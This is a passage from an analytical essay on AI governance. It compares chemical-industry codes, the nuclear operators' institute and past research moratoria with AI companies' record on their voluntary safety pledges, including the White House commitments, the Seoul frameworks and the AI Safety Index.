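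In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides on the study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain why one code could reduce accidents but not pollution. A company that prevents accidents saves on legal claims and insurance. It can do a good deal to prevent them through closer attention from managers, which the code encourages through signed reports and peer pressure. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment and may bring the company no profit, especially where the law doesn't regulate the chemical.

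That fits the difference between the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma. An AI code might therefore do more to prevent leaks of a company's own model than to prevent harm to strangers.

### Outside auditors arrive

In their 2000 paper, King and Lenox suggested that a code might need "informed outsiders" who could inspect members and penalize them. In 2002, the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* reported Lenox's later research, and the industry replied that it had already replaced its old codes with a modern management system. From 2005 it adopted part of King and Lenox's suggestion by requiring every member to hire an accredited outside auditor and complete a first audit by the end of 2007. The American Chemistry Council counts more than 250 companies in the programme and requires them to renew their certification every three years.

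Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, tested whether the audits reduced emissions. They compared the change in emissions at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same years. If emissions had fallen by 20 per cent at members' plants and 15 per cent elsewhere, they would have attributed the extra 5 percentage points to certification. They also used instrumental variables to correct for selection, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no discernible effect on accidents either.

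| Study | What it measured | Plants and years | Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | Toxicity-weighted emissions | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Members and outsiders, adjusted for size, sector and earlier performance | Yearly improvement rose by about 2 points for member companies and 11 for outsiders |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, final version | Toxicity-weighted emissions | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Members and similar outsiders, with instruments | 15.9% more pollution at members' plants |
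| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Serious accidents | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Members and similar outsiders, with an instrument or by matching | 2.99 or 0.66 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants |
| Vidovic and colleagues | Emissions after compulsory certification | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Change at members' plants and at others | No discernible effect |
| Li and colleagues | Accidents after compulsory certification | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Change at members' plants and at others | No discernible effect |

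"No discernible effect" doesn't rule out a small one, but it is still a poor result for a reform that closed the most obvious gap in the code. The way the audits work may explain it. In an earlier draft of the certification study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain that auditors check whether a company has a system for setting, assessing and meeting its goals, not whether the plant emits less than some limit. A company with modest goals and orderly procedures can therefore pass, as a developer can under the White House accord.

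There may also have been little left for certification to improve. Government rules covered 13 per cent of the code's original activities in 1988 but 75 per cent by 2002. If the law already required most of what was in the code, outsiders had to do it too, and the difference between the two groups would shrink. Supporters who hope that voluntary codes prepare the way for law would count that as a success, although the figures don't show that the code caused the new laws.

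Outside audits may have worked better under ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard on which the chemical industry modelled its certification. Vidovic and colleagues regard studies by Potoski and Prakash and by Toffel as the most systematic comparisons of facilities with and without ISO 14001 certification. Both studies found that certified facilities cut pollution more. A third study, by King and others, found a weak effect in the opposite direction.

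### Expulsion, inspectors and modest gains

If membership without conditions attracts bad companies, a code that can expel members should attract fewer of them. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), by Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash, compared four American trade-association codes and found that a credible threat of expulsion helped to prevent this adverse selection. The chemical association also had a threat of expulsion on paper, but it was not credible.

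Expulsion would be harder to use in AI. A chemical association with 160 members can lose one with little effect, but if the White House accord lost one of its six companies, it would no longer cover a large part of frontier AI development, and the company would keep its models and customers. An association also depends on its members' money and goodwill, so its staff have little reason to look for grounds to expel them.

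Selection can also work in a code's favour if a regulator takes account of which companies join. Mexico's Clean Industry programme certifies plants that comply with environmental rules. Foster and Gutierrez (2016), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Voluntary Certification*, found that plants with lower compliance costs were more likely to get certified. Inspectors seem to have used the certificates to decide where to look, and the programme led to more inspections and better targeting. A weak code could help in the same way if inspectors visited companies that refused to join, but they would need the right to enter.

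In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied how the law affected whether American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act followed through on a commitment to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. The same was true if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions, perhaps because a company that signs under threat mainly wants the threat to go away. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

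Frequent inspection seems to help companies keep a voluntary promise, but threatening them into making one may produce a promise they don't keep. Short and Toffel still concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement, and it does the least for the companies that most need to change.

Voluntary environmental programmes tend to produce real but small gains. Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer collected case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan in *Reality Check* (2007), and the typical improvement was around 5 per cent beyond what would have happened anyway. Researchers disagree about the American government's 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals. Vidovic and colleagues list some studies that credit it with large reductions and others that find it achieved nothing. An effect of 5 per cent is hard to detect in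 emissions data, because emissions can stay flat for years and then drop when a plant installs new equipment.

A small average improvement is worth much less where one failure can cause a disaster, because a code that makes most companies slightly more careful may not change the most reckless one.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The strongest case for self-regulation comes from nuclear power, where one failure could cause a disaster. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran American reactors responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. The political scientist Joseph Rees told its story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

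INPO inspected its members' plants rather than relying only on annual self-reports. Its inspection teams included experienced staff from other companies' plants, who could recognise a well-run control room and take good ideas home. The institute graded each plant and showed the grades to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run company had to sit among peers who knew it was badly run. The industry's own insurer also took the grades into account, so poor operation could cost a company money.

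Rees judged that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. His evidence is a detailed history rather than a comparison of members with outsiders, because practically every operator joined at once. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this is typical of concentrated industries and makes it hard to isolate the effect of a code. The government tightened its own nuclear rules in the same years, so the law probably caused some of the improvement. Anyone measuring the effect of the White House accord will face the same difficulty, since it covers most of the leading American developers.

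INPO also had a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licensed the reactors and could close them. King and Lenox report that the institute twice showed its private assessments to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A chief executive who ignored the institute's inspectors therefore risked a shutdown as well as embarrassment.

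The nuclear companies' institute could pass what it knew about a careless member to the commission, which already had the legal power to act. This solved the laboratory players' problem of how to punish a cheat cheaply, because the companies did not need to boycott the member or pay to punish it.

INPO's self-regulation was backed by enforcement. Its founders joined voluntarily and it wrote its own standards, but it could detect and penalise poor conduct, and a state regulator could impose far larger penalties. INPO is good evidence that an industry can do much of an enforcer's daily work, often with more expertise than the state has, but it doesn't show whether the companies would have listened as carefully if the regulator had not existed.

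### Which conditions AI developers meet

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who co-wrote the chemical study, describes what the more effective programmes have in common. These programmes draw on outside coercion, either a threat of government regulation or pressure from campaigning organizations. They also have a clear and impartial way to judge compliance, often through a third party, and a forum where members can revise the rules.

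AI developers already have a forum in the regular meetings under the White House accord. They are few, as the nuclear operators were, and each has some reason to care how the others behave, because a serious accident at one company could lead to emergency laws that affect the rest.

The accord only partly meets the condition of impartial judgement. It requires an outside auditor, but so did Responsible Care after 2005, without measurable benefit. An AI auditor would need to measure results, such as how often a model breaks out of its test environment or helps with a dangerous request, and compare them with a limit set by someone other than the developer. The public would also need to see comparable figures from every developer. King and Lenox could show the weakness of the chemical code only because the law made polluters publish their emissions, and they warned that such a study would be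 almost impossible in many other industries.

Outside coercion is even weaker. The accord's hint of later legislation is a distant threat compared with a commission that can close a reactor immediately. Campaigners can embarrass a developer but can't inspect its models. The accord also has no equivalent of INPO's referral to the commission.

AI developers differ most from the nuclear operators in how they compete. Rees noted that government regulation reduced economic competition among the nuclear companies. Many of them sold electricity in their own territories at prices that state regulators approved, so a company that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a less careful utility. It could also share its best methods without helping a rival. A frontier developer that pauses could lose customers to its rivals, and sharing its methods could help them compete. An inspector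 from another AI company would also see the secrets that their employer most wants to copy. An AI institute modelled on INPO could use its grades and meetings of chief executives, but it would probably need inspectors who don't work for a competitor.

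## Historical moratoria that had no enforcer

In a moratorium, everyone who could do a certain kind of work agrees to stop for a while. The nuclear operators' institute inspected its members' reactors but never asked all of them to stop work together. Four well-known moratoria relied at first only on consent. Biologists suspended some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, the three nuclear powers at the time suspended weapons tests in 1958, influenza researchers suspended work on more transmissible bird flu in 2012, and leading scientists asked their colleagues in 2015 not to create babies with edited genes.

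### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975

Recombinant DNA is genetic material spliced together from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught Mertz on a summer course, phoned Berg to talk him out of it, and Berg dropped the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a splicing method simple enough for many laboratories to use, and scientists concerned about the hazards asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into them.

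A committee chaired by Berg responded in July 1974 with an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Its eleven signers, who included Cohen and Boyer, asked scientists everywhere to join them in "voluntarily deferring" experiments that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that spliced in genes from animal viruses. They asked only for care with genes from animals. They admitted that nobody had demonstrated a danger and that the delay would mean losing some worthwhile experiments. As a plan for ending the halt, they asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funded most of this research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

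Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, claims that everyone observed the moratorium, although many scientists disliked it. He is not a neutral witness, but Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a review for an American bioethics commission, knew of no violation either. Nobody inspected laboratories, so someone could have broken the moratorium in secret. But academic biologists get credit for an experiment only when they publish it, and publishing would have revealed the violation. An AI company, however, can profit from a model without disclosing when or how it trained the model.

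The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Berg's committee invited 150 people, including 60 from abroad and 16 reporters. The participants concluded, over some loud objections, that the research should go ahead under strict rules. On the day they finished, an NIH committee adopted their draft statement as interim rules for federally funded work, ending a purely voluntary halt that had lasted seven months.

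Full NIH guidelines followed in July 1976. They set precautions for each kind of experiment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and protective clothing, and required weakened bacteria for riskier work. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, legislators proposed various legal controls, but none became law. However, NIH could withhold funding from anyone who ignored the guidelines, so the guidelines that replaced the moratorium had an enforcer.

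Scientists broke the new rules at least twice. In early 1977 two researchers at the University of California, San Francisco cloned rat genes with a carrier molecule that NIH had approved but not yet certified. Cook-Deegan reports that one of them learned of the problem on 4 February but did not destroy the clones until 19 March. The public learned of it on 30 September from a reporter at *Science*, and NIH took no further action. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad. He had to resign as department chair and lost several grants.

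Scientists complied better with the voluntary moratorium than with the enforced rules that replaced it. This is a poor argument for doing without an enforcer, because the moratorium was much shorter and ended before the races to clone valuable genes. Cook-Deegan compares the scientists to racing drivers, who will hold their positions for a few laps under a caution flag but would not accept a permanent limit on their engines.

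Control through funding also doesn't extend to privately funded research. Private laboratories followed the DNA guidelines voluntarily. But when the American government stopped paying for research on in vitro fertilization, the work moved to private clinics, where officials could neither control nor monitor it. Frontier AI developers rely mainly on private money, so a threat to withhold research grants would have little effect on them.

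### Was there money at stake?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for an AI treaty, cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept prohibitions on their own research. The standard objection is that those scientists faced little commercial pressure. The campaign site GMWatch contrasts 1975 with the present era of what Weiner called "pervasive commercialisation". Berg himself thought the Asilomar model would work less well for later controversies, partly because of "economic self-interest".

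The historian Doogab Yi argues in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) that commercial interest in gene cloning began before the moratorium. A few weeks before the Berg letter, he recounts, the New York Times was already describing bacteria as possible insulin factories. A licensing manager at Stanford read the article and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to seek a patent. Cohen submitted the paperwork to the university in June 1974, a month before the letter he signed appeared in print, and Stanford filed the application in November, in the middle of the moratorium. Boyer was thinking about producing insulin as early as 1974, and in April 1976 he co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech. Scientists from Merck, General Electric and Searle were also at Asilomar, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*.

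Yi shows that some of the leading scientists expected the technology to make money. Whether the halt cost them any is less clear. Cohen and Boyer had already done the experiments behind the patent, and applying for it didn't require any of the work they had promised to defer. An insulin maker would have wanted to clone animal or human genes, and the letter called only for care in that work.

The race to clone insulin began after Asilomar. With the commercial prize close, a UCSF laboratory broke the rules, and Genentech legally avoided them by building an artificial insulin gene, which the NIH rules on natural genes didn't cover. But rules can also help business. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that local regulation around Boston made it possible for the modern biotechnology industry to operate there.

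### Nuclear tests, 1958–1961

On 31 March 1958, days after finishing its largest series of nuclear tests so far, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing on its own. This put great political pressure on Washington, according to the National Security Archive. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a system for detecting tests was technically feasible. President Dwight Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations on a permanent ban began, and Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union resumed testing in the autumn, while the American test series was still under way, but by early November all three countries had stopped.

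The Soviet announcement resembles the reversible pause that Irving recommends to AI companies, because the Soviet Union resumed testing when the others were slow to follow. But it had chosen a moment when it had little to lose by stopping, and an AI company could do the same by announcing a pause just after it finished training a model.

The halt in nuclear testing rested on separate announcements that weakened over time. Eisenhower's promise expired at the end of 1959, when he declared the United States free to test but promised to give notice first. Time's *Nikita Khrushchev* (1961) reports that Khrushchev had vowed for months not to resume testing unilaterally. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear lessons unlearned* calls the moratorium fragile from the start because the weapons establishments were pushing hard to test again.

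France, which had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and three more by the end of April 1961. The other nuclear powers didn't respond by testing, and the halt lasted more than a year after the first French test. But France was an American ally, and the Soviet government later mentioned the French tests when explaining why it had resumed Soviet testing.

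Meanwhile, the talks on a permanent ban stalled over how to check for underground explosions. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviets feared that inspectors would discover how vastly they had exaggerated their number of deliverable weapons. An AI company that has oversold its progress might have the same reason to keep evaluators out.

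On 31 August 1961 the Kremlin announced that it would resume nuclear testing (Bowdoin College, *Beneath the Surface*, 2023), and it set off the first explosion the next day. By the end of October it had tested a bomb of about fifty megatons. The United States responded with a small underground test on 15 September but didn't begin a large series of atmospheric tests until 1962. President John F. Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had resumed testing "without warning but after a great deal of preparation" (Realtime1960s, *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*).

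An AI pause would share the weakness he complained about. The other side learned of the breach at once, because nobody could hide a large explosion in the atmosphere, and it could retaliate. But retaliation couldn't cancel the head start that the Soviet Union had gained by preparing in secret. An AI developer could likewise keep a promise not to train a new model while buying chips and collecting data for the day it restarted.

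Fallout from the new tests alarmed the public and helped bring about the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal, which avoided the argument about inspectors. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* lists France among the major countries that did not sign.

### Bird flu, 2012–2013

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but kills many of those it infects. By late 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had made versions that could spread between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. On 20 December, the American government asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work, as Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reports.

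A month later the two teams announced a 60-day pause on research that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The Independent counted 39 signatories. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reports that the chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board promoted the idea with Fouchier and Kawaoka, so officials were already watching although the pause was voluntary.

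The 60-day pause lasted a year because governments needed time to decide what safeguards to require, and they came to different answers. Dutch advisers considered an enhanced version of the second-highest safety level sufficient, while Canada insisted on the highest (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012, *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*). In January 2013 the researchers ended the pause themselves with a letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. They argued that the benefits outweighed the risks because a virus that spreads between mammals might also emerge in nature.

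There is no public record of a breach, but there was little temptation to commit one. The two leading teams had finished their main experiments before they stopped, and they helped organize the pause, so they had no rival to fear. They also judged when it was safe to resume, even though they were the people who most wanted to.

### Edited babies, 2015–2018

By 2015 CRISPR, a cheap gene-editing tool, had made it realistic to alter human embryos in ways that later generations would inherit. In March, *Don't edit the human germ line* (2015) warned that nobody knew what information parents would need about the risks and that medical uses could lead to genetic enhancement. *A prudent path forward for genomic engineering and germline gene modification* (Baltimore, Berg and colleagues, 2015) called on scientists to discourage any clinical use while the discussion continued. David Baltimore and Paul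 Berg had both signed the 1974 letter.

An international summit that December reached a similar conclusion. According to its statement, quoted in *Human germline gene editing holds great promise, dire possibilities*, scientists had not adequately explored the safety issues, compelling cases were few, and many countries already had bans. Laboratory research could continue, and the organizers wanted regular reviews of the position on clinical use. Unlike the 1974 letter, the statement didn't lead directly to rules from a body that funded most of the work.

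In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had kept the work from the public throughout the pregnancy, so the public learned of the breach only when nobody could undo it. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison at the end of 2019.

Most scientists had respected the call, but a single breach still led to the birth of the gene-edited twins. The risk of such a breach grows with the number of people who can commit one, and by 2018 any skilled team with access to CRISPR and a fertility clinic could.

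### The four compared

| Halt | Number of actors | How visible a breach was | Reward for breaking ranks | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 11 signers; about 150 people at Asilomar | Low in the laboratory, high on publication | Scientific priority; commercial prospects still some way off | 7 months | NIH rules, backed by funding |
| Nuclear tests | 3 governments; France outside | High for large explosions, lower for small underground ones, very low for preparations | Military advantage over a rival | About 34 months | The Soviet Union resumed |
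| H5N1 transmission | 39 signers | Low in the laboratory, high on publication | Scientific priority, though the leaders already had their first results | 12 months, after a planned 60 days | The researchers, once some governments had set conditions |
| Heritable gene editing | Unknown; any capable laboratory or clinic | Low until a birth or an announcement | Fame, and perhaps a market in fertility treatment | About 44 months until the first announced breach | No formal end; He Jiankui broke it |

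The DNA and flu halts ended in an orderly way after public bodies set conditions for restarting the research. The other two had no agreed plan for what would follow, and somebody broke them. This suggests using a voluntary AI pause to gain time for writing rules, and deciding before it starts who will write them. But the halts that ended well were also the shortest, and their members had the least to gain from cheating, so planning may not explain the difference.

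Four cases are too few to establish a pattern. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, could name only one earlier suspension of biomedical research in the United States, the DNA moratorium. The four cases are also a biased sample because they are famous, and a halt that nobody joins rarely becomes well known. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) mentions work on the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried to prevent a nuclear catastrophe. In 1939 he asked colleagues to keep their findings on nuclear fission secret, but a French team published anyway. Including more such failures would make voluntary restraint look less promising.

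The DNA moratorium doesn't show whether scientists would have accepted strict limits for decades, because the danger turned out to be small and they could relax the rules. Berg writes that hundreds of millions of experiments have since caused no documented harm to public health. James Watson, one of the eleven signers, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to the magazine Distillations.

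Of the four moratoria, only the nuclear test moratorium restrained parties who stood to gain something comparable to what AI developers believe they could gain. It also had the fewest members and the most visible breaches, which should have helped, but it lasted less than three years. Even that would be a very long pause for an AI company, because its customers could leave for a competitor while it waited, a risk the governments of 1958 did not face.

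## Checks on whether AI companies kept their pledges

Unlike the biologists of 1974, AI companies can profit from their work without publishing it. Outsiders who check the promises of 2023 and 2024 therefore depend largely on what the companies choose to reveal.

### The White House scorecard

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies that accepted the White House commitments of July 2023. The eight commitments are too vague to score directly, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no items. For example, they split the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws into two items: whether the company offers bounties or prizes for reporting weaknesses in its AI systems, and whether its existing bug bounties cover AI. A company got 1 for an item if its own public documents showed that the answer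 was yes, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers read hundreds of documents that the companies had released by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 363, or 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. Small gaps between companies therefore mean little, such as the one between OpenAI, which came first with 25 items, and Anthropic, which came second with 24.

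The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Microsoft 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it joined only in July 2024 and so had five months to show results.

| Commitment | Items | Average score | Behind the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% | Companies that make neither passed automatically |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do; 5 published safety evaluations |
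| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% | 2 showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority or resources |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum; 2 shared non-public information with the government |
| Have testers attack models to find weaknesses | 3 | 35% | 2 covered every kind of risk the commitment lists |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | None met the item on helping citizens understand AI |
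| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | 11 companies scored zero |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model. The paper gives two averages for the commitment to protect them because it counts Palantir as 0 per cent in one place and 100 per cent in another, but the commitment ranks last with either average.

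The top score is partly due to the scoring method. Half of the sixteen companies didn't make models that produce audio or images, so they had nothing to label and mostly got full marks. The other eight still averaged 84 per cent, many of them by following a shared industry standard. Without the four labelling items, the overall average would fall from 53 to about 47 per cent. The scoring was stricter on model weights, where a company that hardly develops models could get 0 for not describing how it protects its weights.

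### Why a zero may not mean a broken promise

Wang and colleagues scored each company only on what it published itself, ignoring leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in full and score nothing for them.

If two companies both let only a dozen engineers handle their model weights, but only one describes this in a blog post, only that company gets a point. A company can also get a point for describing a rule that its staff ignore. An outsider who reads only published documents can't detect either error. Someone would have to enter the company, look at its records and talk to the engineers.

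Some secrecy is sensible, since detailing a company's defences could help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three items on model weights, so a company can evidently reveal something without exposing its defences. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing the actions they took on each promise. They also want future codes to define what counts as enough evidence.

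Several companies had already published accounts of how they kept the commitments that were more favourable than the scorecard. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limitations. The researchers counted that as public reporting and gave points for information sharing only when a company passed on something it had not made public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but got no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. The three-page text of the commitments was too vague to settle what Meta and Salesforce had promised.

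The researchers could also be lenient, giving a company credit for a good deed without deducting any for conduct that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

### The Seoul frameworks

The central promise made in Seoul in May 2024 is easier to check, because each company agreed to publish a safety framework by a fixed date. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that the frameworks were due by the AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Sixteen companies made the promise at first, and four joined later.

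METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks the frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) reported that three of the original sixteen companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had detailed frameworks in August 2024. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR listed frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies, though xAI's was only a draft.

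In December 2025 METR still counted twelve companies with a published framework. xAI had finished its framework by then, but no other company had joined the list. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had kept the promise, but the other five signatories that had not kept it were from other countries.

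Counting published documents is a lenient test of whether companies kept their pledge. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, checked the original sixteen a week after the deadline and found that most had not fully met the commitment. It counted Meta among these, even though Meta had published a framework.

METR's comparisons describe the frameworks without grading them. The documents have much in common. They explain how the company will test for severe risks and protect its models from theft, what safeguards it will apply at release, and who will be accountable. METR adds that listing a framework doesn't mean endorsing it.

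*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, graded twelve AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Companies could do much better by copying one another, since one that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54 per cent.

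The companies did not promise in Seoul to match the nuclear industry, so a score of 18 per cent doesn't prove a breach. They did promise to define thresholds of intolerable risk, however, and all twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, so they could keep that promise without pausing.

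Several frameworks measure a model's risk against what competitors' models already make possible, so standards could decline gradually, as contributions did in the public goods game.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies appeared to have weakened their commitments without a clear justification. This may be a clearer breach than vague wording, because *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lets companies change their approach but requires them to explain and justify the changes in public updates.

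*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it often remains unclear whether companies follow the frameworks they have written, and proposes that they hire outsiders to check. By the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to such reviews.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, outsiders could see that it had not published a safety report for the model, which it presented as its most capable so far. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes three promises that the omission seemed to break. Google told the White House in 2023 that it would publish safety evaluations for major new models, and it made similar promises under a G7 code later that year and in Seoul in 2024.

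Google said on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming". A day later, one of its product directors told the news site TechCrunch that the model had no report because the release was "experimental". But TIME reports that Google had already made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

The first safety document, called a model card, came out 22 days after the release. It was six or eight pages long (news reports differ), with only a short section on safety tests. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with specific results. The model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking, though Google concluded that it was not yet dangerous. The document mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.

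In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a "troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI UK. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models underwent rigorous checks, some by outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It named three other outside testers to TIME. It also confirmed that the institute had received the model only after the public release.

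Google's defence is stronger on testing than on reporting. The company says it tested the model before release, and the Seoul text doesn't require a government to do the testing. But Google had also promised to explain what part outsiders played, and it did so five months late, after journalists and parliamentarians had asked. The Seoul text contains no deadline for reporting on a new model, so Google can argue that it kept its word. That argument would be more persuasive if Google had kept the model from the public until the safety report was ready, because the report was of limited use to people who had already been using the model for a month.

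The letter asked Google to count any publicly accessible model as deployed and to set a timetable for future reports. These changes would have settled most of the dispute.

OpenAI and xAI also fell short. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model", according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. When the letter came out in late August, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it released in July. PauseAI UK's director said the group had chosen Google because its AI laboratory is in London.

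Google argued that its promise didn't yet cover its model because the model was "experimental", and OpenAI argued that its promise didn't cover its model at all because it was "not a frontier model". Neither company denied that the report was missing. A code can make such arguments harder by defining in advance which releases it covers.

### The AI Safety Index

The most recent broad check, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and the companies' answers to a survey. The grades run from A+ to F.

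| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Information sharing | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B− | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B− | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | D− | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | D | F |
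| DeepSeek | D | F | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | D− | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of systems far more capable than today's. The report finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

The index mostly grades companies against the reviewers' idea of good practice. One of the 37 indicators concerns the Seoul commitments, and most of the others cover things a company may never have promised. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, didn't sign in Seoul, so their lack of a framework isn't a breach. Mistral and Z.ai did sign, and they still had no full framework more than a year after the deadline.

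The experts' comments also show how little a published framework can require. They found no procedure at xAI linking a breach of its risk thresholds to a decision about releasing the model. OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisory group. It remains unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release that executives wanted.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its fears. The indicators also favour companies that cooperate with the institute. The information-sharing grade counts whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A reader who is less worried about superintelligence could reasonably give the existential-safety column less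 weight, but companies with an F in almost every category would still score badly.

Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their model weights openly. It told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models, and can build in the safety controls they need. It added that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is also dangerous. The customers' role is a fair reason not to expect Mistral to control every use of its models, but neither argument explains why Mistral couldn't publish the framework it had promised in Seoul.

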